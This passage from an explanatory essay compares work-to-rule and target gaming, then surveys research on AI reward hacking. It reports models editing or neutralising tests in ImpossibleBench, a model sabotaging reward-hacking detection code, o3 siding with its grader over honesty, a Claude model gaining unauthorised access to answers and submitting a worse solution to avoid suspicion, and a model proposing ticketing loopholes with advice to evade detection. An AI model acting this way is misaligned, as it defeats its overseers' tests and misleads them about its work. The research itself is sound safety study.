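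So the classification covers both practices, but under different variants, and three of its four variants can occur without anyone gaming a measure. Garrabrant wrote in *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that Goodhart's law "is not a single phenomenon". Calling literal compliance an instance of the law therefore explains little unless the writer identifies the variant, which writers find hard. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* describes policies that track good governance in normal conditions and diverge from it under stress. It labels this regressional, although it sounds extremal by Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions.

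### When a score can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, approached the question more formally. They compared two scores, a true one and a proxy, over a set of policies, meaning complete ways of behaving. If J₁(a) is the average true score from policy a, and J₂(a) its average proxy score, the pair is hackable when there are two policies a and b such that

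J₁(a) < J₁(b) and J₂(a) > J₂(b)

The proxy then ranks policy a above policy b, although b has the higher true score. If the proxy and the true score never rank two policies in opposite orders, the pair is unhackable, and nobody can lower the true score by raising the proxy.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable. Under that proxy, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms.

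Counting all the rooms equally can also fail. Suppose the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3. Cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 and cleaning only the kitchen scores 1, but the clean kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms combined. A count of rules kept has the same weakness. The British railwaymen who read minor rules strictly and neglected the duty to avoid delay would have scored well on it.

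Both proxies in the call centre are hackable. Slow literalism follows ten rules to customary work's nine but solves 28 fewer problems. Dropping calls scores 90 calls to customary work's 60 but solves 30 fewer problems. Of the ten pairs that the five ways of working make, the rule count puts three in the wrong order and the call count puts four. One definition therefore covers both a proxy made of rules and a proxy made of calls, which is probably the best formal support for the view that literal compliance and target gaming are one phenomenon.

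But ties don't count under the definition, and the hostile clerk chooses among tied options. The call count ties only one pair, while the rule count ties four. Suppose the company abolished rules until all five ways of working complied with those that were left. Every clerk would then get the same rule count, and a constant score is unhackable under the definition. A hostile clerk could now drop calls, solve only 20 problems and still have a perfect record. She would be exploiting what the rules leave open, without raising any score. A defender of the one-phenomenon view could reply that a constant score is no proxy at all, but would then have to accept that some literal compliance isn't a Goodhart effect. The train drivers' half-hour engine checks were partly like this, because the rule allowed a one-minute check as well as a thirty-minute one.

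A later definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes from Laidlaw and colleagues, catches more of these cases. It counts a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true score than some reference policy. If the reference is customary work, which solves 50 problems, the call target is hackable because maximising it solves only 20. The rule count is hackable too, since all three ways of keeping ten rules solve fewer than 50. But one of those ways is careful work, which few managers would call hacking. The definition is meant for proxies that correlate with the goal under the reference policy. Calls closed would probably qualify, but rules kept might not if clerks skip the tenth rule because it gets in the way of solving problems.

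Skalse and colleagues also concluded that when people choose from a finite list, there is usually a proxy that distinguishes between some options, misses other differences, and never reverses the true order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding a technical condition. The condition excludes, for instance, a choice between only two options, where a proxy that tells them apart must either match the true order or reverse it.

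The safety disappears when people can mix their options freely. Suppose the company gives clerks 0 for dropping calls and 1 for anything else. Among the five ways of working, this score never misleads, because dropping calls is the worst. But a clerk who tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to drop calls or work normally averages 0.5 on the score and solves an average of 35 problems a day, while slow literalism scores 1 but solves only 22. Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens to every informative proxy that doesn't rank all policies exactly as the true score does, provided the set of policies is rich enough.

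They admit that their definition may be too strict. A looser one could ignore small reversals, and with a tolerance of ten problems, careful work would not count as a failure of the rule score. They also warn that a proxy can be hackable without anybody hacking it. The mathematics shows where the damage could occur, but it does not model people or their reasons for causing it.

### Loopholes between obeying and refusing

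Psychologists have studied those reasons mostly in families. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, proposed that people use a loophole when they don't want to obey a request but refusing it would have bad consequences for them. For example, a child whose mother says she doesn't want to see anything on the floor might heap all her toys on the bed. The child keeps her toys within reach and can claim to have misunderstood.

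The researchers surveyed 260 parents about 425 children. The parents reported that 60 per cent of the children used loopholes or had done so in the past. The children typically started at five or six, did it most at seven or eight, and did it less from about nine or ten. Some parents said the first loophole came at age two, but that was more likely honest confusion.

Bridgers and colleagues then asked 55 adults to read short stories in which a child obeyed, refused or found a loophole. The adults expected a loophole to cause less trouble than refusal, by about 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and they thought parents would find it funnier. Twenty children aged four to ten, too few to settle much, also expected less trouble from a loophole, and the older ones seemed to see a bigger difference.

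In *Loopholes*, a later paper that builds on this work, people reported using loopholes most often with equals or with someone above them. They predicted that others would use loopholes when goals conflicted and refusing would have bad consequences. The paper opens with an example from the Russian revolution of 1917, when officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a march of mill-workers. The Cossacks lined up their horses as ordered, then sat still while the marchers ducked under the horses.

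Work-to-rule fits this account closely, since railwaymen in Italy and air traffic controllers in New York had a grievance and could not lawfully strike. The account also explains why someone would follow the rules slowly and literally instead of dropping calls. Dropping calls does slightly more damage, but it breaks a rule, and a supervisor can punish it. None of this requires a score, and the child with the toys is not trying to make the floor as clear as possible.

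A loophole gives less protection than this may suggest. Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023), in *Skirting the Sacred*, gave 360 adults stories about adults, including colleagues, bosses and housemates. In ordinary stories, participants expected using a loophole to cause 1.1 points less trouble than refusing on a scale from 0 to 10, but 4.3 points more than obeying. When the conduct was morally wrong, the advantage over refusing shrank to a quarter of a point, which was not distinguishable from zero. In one of these stories, a man told to put back a neighbour's parcel did so and took a different parcel. If the same holds at work, nurses whose literal compliance endangered patients could expect little leniency for having followed the rules. But participants were rating brief invented stories, and a union can protect its members in ways that are not available to a child or a housemate.

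Someone who uses a loophole has to understand what the person making the request wanted. Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, define a loophole as conduct that fits a possible reading of a request but not the intended one. They argue that a program which merely maximises a score does not exploit loopholes in this sense, because it never works out the designer's intention and then chooses something else. A person gaming a target often knows its purpose but doesn't need to. The call-centre clerk, for example, could drop calls all day without knowing why the company counts them.

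Language models have since blurred this contrast. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as they could but to comply with any request, and then had a user ask for "some". One model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave only one object in 318 of 480 trials, although when asked separately it always answered that the user wanted more than one. It gave only one even when it had 10,000, and the object's price made no difference, whereas a person would probably give away paper clips more freely than gold rings. Other models, including several of similar strength, usually gave more than one. A conflicting goal and a duty to comply were enough to produce literal compliance, without hostility towards the user, in a model that could identify what the user meant.

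### Where the views predict different things

If literal compliance and target gaming are one phenomenon, the harm in both should be a side effect of optimizing for a proxy. If they are two, people should cause harm deliberately when they follow rules literally and accidentally when they game targets. If the difference depends on motive, people who want to cause harm should do so deliberately through either rules or targets.

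One test is whether people would accept a harmless way to get the same score. An ambulance manager who could have reached 75 per cent honestly would presumably have done so, since altering the records was risky. A union would not want a way to keep every rule without delaying trains, because its campaign would then have no force. The one-phenomenon view can't explain this difference. The difference also doesn't match the distinction between rules and targets. The Alberta school board that removed books out of caution was following a rule and had no evident wish to cause harm, and a clerk could drop calls on purpose to discredit the call target. Hart and Moore's disappointed caterer, who skimps on the cake, does harm with no rule or target involved.

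Openness also depends mostly on motive. A union has to tell the employer why the trains are late and what would make them run on time. People who game a target for a bonus tend to keep quiet, because they would lose the bonus if the employer found out. But a clerk who carries out a foolish order to spite her supervisor may keep quiet too, and the FAA found hardly any culprits in 1968, although the controllers' union had announced its campaign. So unless someone is also making a demand, a manager can't reliably tell literal compliance from target gaming by whether it is concealed.

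#### Stronger incentives

The views differ most clearly over what happens when an employer pushes harder. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which too much pressure on a measure is merely useless, from a strong one, in which it does harm. They proved that the result depends on how common very large discrepancies between measure and goal are. If these are rare enough, the highest scores still come mostly from good work, but if they are common, the highest scores come mostly from the discrepancy. A count of closed calls allows large discrepancies, because a clerk can hang up on almost everybody. If the measure is instead how many of ten rules a clerk follows, the score can't go above ten however hard the employer pushes.

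Suppose a well-meaning clerk values each solved problem at 1 and receives a bonus of b for each closed call. Customary work is then worth 50 + 60b to her, and dropping calls is worth 20 + 90b, so she starts dropping calls when b exceeds 1. If the company pays the bonus only on the first 60 calls, dropping calls is worth 20 + 60b and she never has a reason to switch. *Take Goodhart Seriously* recommends a similar limit for AI, on the grounds that nobody can know in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful.

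A hostile clerk who must keep all ten rules responds differently. If each problem she solves is worth −1 to her, slow literalism is worth −22 + 25b and passing hard calls to colleagues is worth −30 + 50b. With no bonus she prefers slow literalism, but above a bonus of 0.32 she passes on hard calls and solves 30 problems rather than 22. The bonus then slightly improves her work, though a large enough one would corrupt her colleague. Harsher penalties for breaking rules would not affect her, since she breaks none, but they might frighten her colleague out of customary work, and the company would then solve five fewer problems.

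Competition matters in a similar way. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* argues that any proxy in a competitive system becomes a target for the competitors. If the call centre promotes whoever closes the most calls, an honest clerk falls behind colleagues who hang up on callers, and may start to copy them. A work-to-rule depends on workers not competing with one another, because anyone who keeps up the old pace weakens it. Ending the ranking of clerks by calls closed should therefore reduce dropped calls but have little effect on a dispute over pay.

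#### More rules or more measures

When the available ways of working stay the same, an added requirement can only remove some of them, so it can't make the worst possible result worse or the best one better. This was the case when the company required ten rules and 50 calls. But a new rule often changes the work. If an eleventh rule requires clerks to read every detail back to the caller, a hostile clerk has one more thing to do slowly, and well-meaning clerks lose time too.

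The right rule or measure to add depends on the company's problem. A minimum number of calls would prevent clerks from slowing work by following the rules literally, whereas another rule about conduct would make the slowdown worse. To stop dropped calls, the company could forbid clerks to hang up first, or count callers who ring again within a week. *Building less-flawed metrics* traces most failures of measurement to unsuitable data, imperfect correlation, misuse of correlations or confusion about the goal. Better data on repeat callers would help with the problem of unsuitable data. But if the company had never decided whether it wanted quick or thorough answers, no combination of counts would satisfy it.

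All this suggests that literal compliance and target gaming both exploit the gap between what a rule or target checks and what it is meant to achieve, but that people exploit it for different reasons. The one-phenomenon view is still useful as a warning that any checkable stand-in leaves something out, but it doesn't predict who will take advantage of the omission or whether paying more will help.

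### When the motive doesn't match the method

An employer can also turn a rule into a target, or a target into a rule. If the company starts ranking its offices by the percentage of rules kept, clerks may tick the box for a privacy notice they never read out. They are secretly gaming a target made of rules. Conversely, a hostile clerk who must take at least 50 calls a day can work to rule by closing exactly 50 and refusing to answer any more that day. Sorting cases by whether the proxy is a rule or a number would misclassify both.

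People sometimes do damage by following rules without any ulterior motive. A new clerk who has not yet learned that everyone skips the tenth rule closes fewer calls than her colleagues, but she is neither protesting nor chasing a score. *Scaling the social dynamics of useful rule breaking* discusses the work of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who called rule-breaking like her colleagues' "functional illegality". Views based on motive have to allow for people like the clerk, who are only doing as they were told.

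The hardest cases to classify involve fear. Suppose a clerk mainly wants to avoid blame, and every call she handles carries the same small risk of a complaint. If she follows the rules slowly and literally, she handles 25 calls a day and faces half the risk she would face by working carefully and handling 50. She therefore behaves exactly as the hostile clerk does, but her motive is more like the ambulance managers'. She is protecting her record, not trying to cause delay, and may even regret the delay.

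A manager could tell a frightened clerk from a hostile one by changing one thing at a time. A credible promise not to punish honest mistakes should make the frightened clerk work faster but have no effect on the hostile one. A pay settlement should do the reverse. If neither has any effect, the clerk may be new and not know about the tenth rule.

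## AI trained on outcomes: exploiting the grader, 2016 to 2026

An AI model in training can end up working like the clerk who hung up on callers to raise her count, though it has no pay claim and no supervisor to resent. Developers often train models on outcomes because checking a result is much easier than judging how the model reached it. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a short program can compare an answer with the correct one or run some tests. It causes problems when the model can pass the check without doing the task.

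### How training spreads a shortcut

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using only the grader's scores. A program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers gets the same full marks as a correct program, so training reinforces both.

Suppose a model takes such a shortcut in 10 of its first 1,000 attempts. The shortcut always passes, and honest attempts pass one time in ten. The developers keep the 109 attempts that passed, 99 honest attempts and 10 shortcuts, and train the model to produce the same mix. Shortcuts now make up 9 per cent of its attempts, up from 1 per cent. The table shows how this share changes if they repeat the process, for tasks of different difficulty.

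| Honest attempts that pass | Shortcuts at the start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 5 in 10 | 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 9.2% | 50% | 91% |

Shortcuts spread more slowly when real algorithms take smaller steps and honest attempts also improve with practice. But shortcuts still have the greatest advantage on tasks the model can hardly do honestly. A shortcut cannot spread if the model never tries it, so what the model knows before training also matters.

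A model can exploit its grader without understanding that it is cheating. In 2016, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes this as reward hacking by a model with no concept of reward.

### Two meanings of "rule-based reward"

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described the reward used to train its reasoning model R1 as "rule-based". The phrase can mislead, because the rules belonged to the grader, a fixed program that checked the model's final answers to mathematics problems and ran tests on its code. The grader also rewarded the model for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format, which is a minor rule about conduct. But the training was mainly outcome-based, since most of the score depended on whether the answer was right, not on whether the model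 had followed written rules. Liu and colleagues list R1 under "verifiable rewards", which is a clearer name.

DeepSeek preferred a fixed program as grader partly because a model in that role is easier to fool. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem when they trained a model to question other models and uncover bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, then tried a yes-or-no reward on models in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. Both rewards failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. It did better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, but Rosu and Wang also had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms rare.

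### Tests that contradict the task

Models can also exploit a grader that is a fixed program if its tests are poor. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models do this. They took programming tasks from two existing collections, LiveCodeBench, which has short self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which has faults from real software projects, and altered the tests to contradict the written task. In one problem the correct count was 2, but the altered test accepted only 3. They told the models to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so any model that passed had cheated.

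OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer was changed, but only 2.9 per cent of short problems changed in the same way. When a second test was added that contradicted the first, it passed 54 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks.

Some models edited the tests, which broke their instructions. Others obeyed the letter of "do not modify the tests" but made the tests meaningless. They wrote code that counted how often the test had called it and gave a different answer the second time, or that returned an object that compared as equal to anything. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and its predecessor o3 used a mixture of such methods, while more than 79 per cent of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of editing tests. A ban on editing would therefore have stopped most of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, but much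 less of that by GPT-5 and o3.

Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the short problems. When instructed only to implement the written task and not to modify the tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85 per cent of the contradictory ones. When instructed to stop and report any flawed test, and not to shape their code to pass it, GPT-5 cheated on 1 per cent and o3 on 33 per cent. On SWE-bench, a similar change only reduced GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 per cent.

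When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved legitimate performance and stopped the models from editing the tests, but it did not stop subtler cheating.

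Zhong and colleagues did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so their results do not show how much of this conduct came from it. The results also do not show whether a model understood that it was doing wrong. That question may not matter to people who test models. NIST, the American standards agency, treats a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule. It gives the example of models that were supposed to fix faults in a software project and found information about later versions in the project's history.

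### From cheating to other misconduct

MacDiarmid and colleagues, in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), found that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks can also start to misbehave in other ways. They taught a model about ways to cheat, either through documents or in its instructions, and then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals, which the training had not rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

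After ordinary safety training, which was based on conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when working on its own with tools. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. One explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions also learns to disregard what people want more generally, while a model that has permission to cheat does not. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, warn that this remedy is only partial and can still have unwanted effects. MacDiarmid and colleagues also chose tasks they knew to be vulnerable and told the model about the tricks, so their figures show that such misconduct can happen but don't measure how often it does in normal training.

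### Models that side with the grader

A model may also learn to work out what its grader will reward. Meinke calls this "reward-seeking", which concerns a model's reasoning, and distinguishes it from reward hacking, which concerns its actions. A model might notice that it could write code tailored to the tests, expect the grader to detect this, and solve the task properly instead. This is not reward hacking, but the model behaved well only because of the grader, like a clerk who reads out the privacy notice only when she thinks her supervisor is listening.

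Observers cannot tell such a model from one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore varied what a model learned about its grader. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of the model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other, these were reversed. They used training documents because a model given these claims in its instructions might infer that it was being tested.

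An earlier design that described only one authority had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain programming style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The new method solved this by putting two authorities in conflict. Højmark and colleagues tested it on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

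They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The effect of the grader's supposed preference thus grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

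Højmark and colleagues found the same tendency in choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users or leadership, although the strength of the trend varied. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, training had little effect on which one the model sided with. This makes it less likely that later versions had just become more responsive to the documents in general.

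Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. It was more sensitive to its grader than the unmodified model, shifting in the grader's favour by an average of 86 percentage points instead of 33. This fits MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that learning to cheat on one task also affects how a model behaves on others.

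These models were unfinished, but similar conduct has appeared elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The English ambulance services that altered their times had left a visible spike at eight minutes.

The effect does not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checked answers. It may have had too little of this training, or too narrow a range of tasks, for reward-seeking to develop. The effect could also depend on something particular to o3's training.

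### Why reward-seeking might spread

The arithmetic in the shortcut example is a case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If z is 1 for an attempt with some trait and 0 for an attempt without it, and w is the attempt's score, selection changes the trait's share by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where w̄ is the average score and Cov(w, z), the covariance, measures how far the score and the trait go together. In the first round on the hard task, the average score was 0.109 and the covariance 0.00891. Dividing gives 0.082, which is the rise from 1 to 9.2 per cent. The full equation has a second term for traits that themselves change between rounds.

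*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this equation in a language model. The researchers trained the model for 20 steps on school mathematics and tracked features of its internal activity, holding each feature's scores fixed so that only selection could change their average. The equation predicted the changes accurately. Whether a feature strengthened or weakened was related to whether it accompanied correct answers at the start, though the size of the change varied. The equation has no term for whether a trait causes success, so a useless habit can spread if it accompanies good answers.

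*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Suppose developers have enough computing power for 10,000 attempts. With ten kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 attempts at each and can learn tricks that work only there. With 1,000 kinds, it gets ten attempts at each, too few to learn many separate tricks. In both cases, all 10,000 attempts let the model practise working out what the grader checks.

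An earlier mathematical model, in *Physics of RL*, leads to the same hypothesis, provided that thinking about the grader gives the AI some advantage on average and that what it learns this way carries over to other tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The mathematical model treats ordinary skill and skill at pleasing the grader as entirely separate, which its author calls unrealistic. A commenter objected that it leaves out the effort of learning. If the AI still needs the ordinary skill to satisfy each grader, thinking about graders may add effort for little benefit.

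Developers usually respond to a bad shortcut by adding tasks on which it fails. If the prediction is right, this remedy will be less reliable. It works against a trick that depends on one kind of test, but a model that looks for whatever the current grader rewards can pass the new tasks too.

### Loopholes in simulated regulations

The graders described so far checked code, answers or investigations. In June 2026 Liu and colleagues asked whether the same pressure would lead a model to exploit society's rules. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulatory settings. Thirty-two reconstruct real rules, on subjects such as drug patents, insider share sales and airline tickets, with known loopholes that have since been closed. Another 20 are invented settings with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those settings to imaginary worlds such as a magical academy.

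The model reads a regulation, its own role and the points available for different outcomes, then writes a plan. A second model identifies the plan's actions and how many points they earn, using details withheld from the first model. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system writes a new rule, called a patch, to close it and adds the patch to the text for the next round. Each setting normally has ten rounds of six plans.

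A plan that breaks a patch gets a reward of 0. A plan that follows the patches gets 0.5, or 1 if it earns more points than any earlier plan. It also gets up to 1 more for its rank among the valid plans in its group. The model's instructions are to score well, with no mention of loopholes.

In the airline setting, travellers earn a point for every dollar they save and 50 for reaching their destination. The trained model proposed, among other things, buying a cheaper ticket to a place beyond their destination and getting off at the stopover. It advised taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final stop, and leaving frequent-flyer numbers off such bookings. The plan matched nine of the ten known amendments to the rules. The frequent-flyer advice looks more like avoiding detection than literal compliance, because the airline could suspend the accounts of passengers who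 broke its terms.

#### How much the model already knew

Across the 32 historical settings, training recovered 61.25 per cent of the known loopholes, and 90.85 per cent of the strategies it produced matched a known loophole. But the original model had probably read about many of these loopholes, because Liu and colleagues had collected them from news reports, forums and policy documents. They compared training with three ways of using the same number of plans without changing the model.

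| Method | Known loopholes found, historical (%) | Strategies that matched one, historical (%) | Loopholes found, invented (%) | Loopholes found, imaginary worlds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling plans in one batch | 53.75 | 84.34 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Prompting again after each patch | 42.81 | 79.32 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Combining and varying the best plans | 53.44 | 78.73 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Training | 61.25 | 90.85 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

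Sampling found nearly seven-eighths as many historical loopholes as training did. If every setting has ten known loopholes, as the airline one does, training found 24 more out of 320. Most of the headline result therefore reflects what the model could already produce when asked for a high-scoring plan.

Training looks more important when compared with the second method, repeated prompting, which also showed the model each new patch but never adjusted its parameters. Training found 18 percentage points more of the loopholes. Patches apparently made it harder for an unchanged model to find the remaining loopholes, and training more than made up for this. Sampling is the fairer comparison for judging what the model already knew, and repeated prompting is fairer for judging what training added once the rules began to change.

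The imaginary worlds help to separate memory of famous loopholes from a general understanding of how rules fail. The model could not have read about the regulations of a magical academy, yet sampling found 60.60 per cent of the loopholes there, more than training did, so it did not need to recognise the particular case. But each of these settings centres on one planted weakness of a familiar type. A varied batch of plans may find that weakness quickly, leaving little for training to add.

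There is some evidence that training taught the model a more general skill. A version trained only on the historical cases scored more than 15 points higher on both planted collections than versions trained directly on those collections, which would also put it ahead of sampling. But Liu and colleagues picked the best of several saved versions for this comparison, which probably inflates the result.

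A model classified whether each strategy matched a known loophole. Its labels matched human judgements on 93 of 100 pairs, so classification errors probably do not explain the overall pattern. They could still affect a gap as small as the one between training and sampling.

#### Literal compliance without a grievance

Italian railwaymen kept to the letter of their rules because they wanted to cause delay and the rules gave them some protection. The model in SocioHack had no dispute with anyone, but it also kept to the letter, because a plan that broke a patch scored nothing, while one that respected the wording and defeated the purpose could score 2. It was like the score-maximising clerk who had to follow ten rules and also close 50 calls. Neither the points nor the patches alone would have led it to do this, but pressure for results within rules was enough to produce literal compliance.

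Liu and colleagues trained the model in five historical settings for 100 rounds instead of ten. In the airline setting, it found 65 loopholes while 54 patches accumulated. Later plans often scored poorly but used the same trick, reworded to satisfy the latest patch, because many patches had banned one form of the trick without addressing its cause. Britain's limit on paying in bronze coins also bans one form of a trick and leaves its cause in place.

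Patching seems to have eventually blocked most attempts, at least for a model of this size. In the final round, no plan passed in four of the five settings, and about one in six passed in the airline setting. Liu and colleagues stress, however, that loopholes kept accumulating. Heavier penalties were less effective. Multiplying the points lost for bad outcomes by 20 delayed the first loophole but hardly reduced the number found.

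Safeguards that look for bad intentions also did little. The model often refused when Liu and colleagues told it outright to hack the system and find a loophole, but it almost never refused when they asked for a high-scoring plan, even though the plans exploited loopholes. When asked afterwards to criticise its own strategies, it flagged only 37 per cent. Lord Denning's first reason in the 1972 railway case, that the drivers had read the rules unreasonably, would still apply to such a plan, but his second, which condemned them for their purpose, would be hard to apply.

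Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the same kind of training to look for gaps in a draft rule before it takes effect. Experts would still have to check each supposed loophole, since the simulation simplifies how institutions work and the model never carries out its plans. It may be sensible for drafters to start with sampling alone, which takes little computation and found many loopholes without any training.

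## AI trained on rules: keeping the letter and missing the purpose, 2022 to 2026

Many of the tasks people give an AI model have no answer that a program can check. A test suite can't measure whether a reply to a worried patient was accurate, relevant and short enough to read. For such work, developers write down what a good answer contains or how the model should proceed, and a second model grades each attempt against that text. Some also hope that grading how the model proceeds will reduce cheating on tests. But the grader checks only what the text mentions, so training reinforces any attempt that scores well, including one with faults the text leaves out.

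### Written principles

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to make a model refuse harmful requests without paying people to label thousands of examples. In the first stage, the model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produced pairs of answers, and a grader picked the one that better fitted a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers used those choices to train a scoring model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

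Models that trained for too long under this reward became harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or told nearly all of them that they were valid, valued and cared for. A grader applying a principle about kindness would probably prefer answers with that phrase. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage such overreactions.

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards, which Mu and colleagues described in 2024, replaced broad principles with small statements that are true or false of an answer, such as that a refusal contains a brief apology or that it passes judgement on the user. A model estimated how likely each statement was to be true, and a formula turned the estimates into a score, which Mu and colleagues added to the usual helpfulness score. On a measure that combined safety with willingness to answer harmless questions, the model they trained this way scored 97.1, against 91.7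 for one trained on human feedback. Small statements are easier to grade and correct than a principle about kindness, but they also make it easier for a model to learn exactly what it can get away with. For example, a refusal can include a brief apology and pass no judgement, yet leave the user with no idea what to do next.

### Checklists as rewards

By 2025 developers were writing a separate checklist, or rubric, for each question. Every criterion k has a weight wₖ. If sₖ is 1 when the answer meets the criterion and 0 when it does not, the reward is

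R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Suppose answers to a question about a child's fever are graded on five criteria. The answer should give the right dose of medicine (weight 3), say when to see a doctor (3), ask the child's age (2), include a disclaimer (1) and contain no false statement (1). A short, accurate answer that covers only the dose and when to see a doctor scores 7 out of 10. A long answer that meets the first four criteria but also recommends antibiotics for every fever scores 9.

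Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far this happens in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions, and compared the training grader's verdicts with those of three stronger models from different companies.

Part of the trouble came from graders that misapplied the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria the model had just begun to earn credit for. When a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, awarded this new credit, all three stronger judges rejected 39 per cent of it early in the medical training and 65 per cent by the end. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Both graders gave credit for half of a two-part requirement, for claims the answer only implied, and for remarks that were roughly on topic, but the weak one did so about seven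 times as often. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the model trained with the weak grader lost a quarter of its improvement later in training, while its training reward kept rising.

A better grader could not make up for what the rubrics left out. The three judges preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8 per cent of the medical questions when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

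About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include and less than 9 per cent to things it should avoid. Nobody can list every way an answer can be wrong or long-winded, though an expert can list the facts it should contain. The rubrics were therefore under-inclusive in Schauer's sense, like the "no dogs" sign that doesn't cover a customer shouting into a phone. The evidence that this imbalance caused the decline is only correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not rebalance the rubrics and train again. They also ran each experiment only once, and their judges were all models, which may share a bias toward short answers.

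Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out a random part of the rubric's criteria at each training step. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a rubric that changes during training as the model's errors come to light, and *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair defects before training starts. Dropping criteria can't fix an omission, because if all the criteria have equal weight, a random half of them gives any answer the same score on average as the full list. An error that no criterion covers still doesn't lower the score. Rewriting the rubric can fix the omission once somebody has spotted the error, which is also how patches worked in SocioHack's simulated regulations.

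### Rewards for each step

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of how models answer difficult science questions, conjectures that rewarding only the final answer teaches them to guess and check, because guessing scores better than giving up and the grader can't distinguish a derivation from a lucky search. It recommends penalising the process as well as the outcome.

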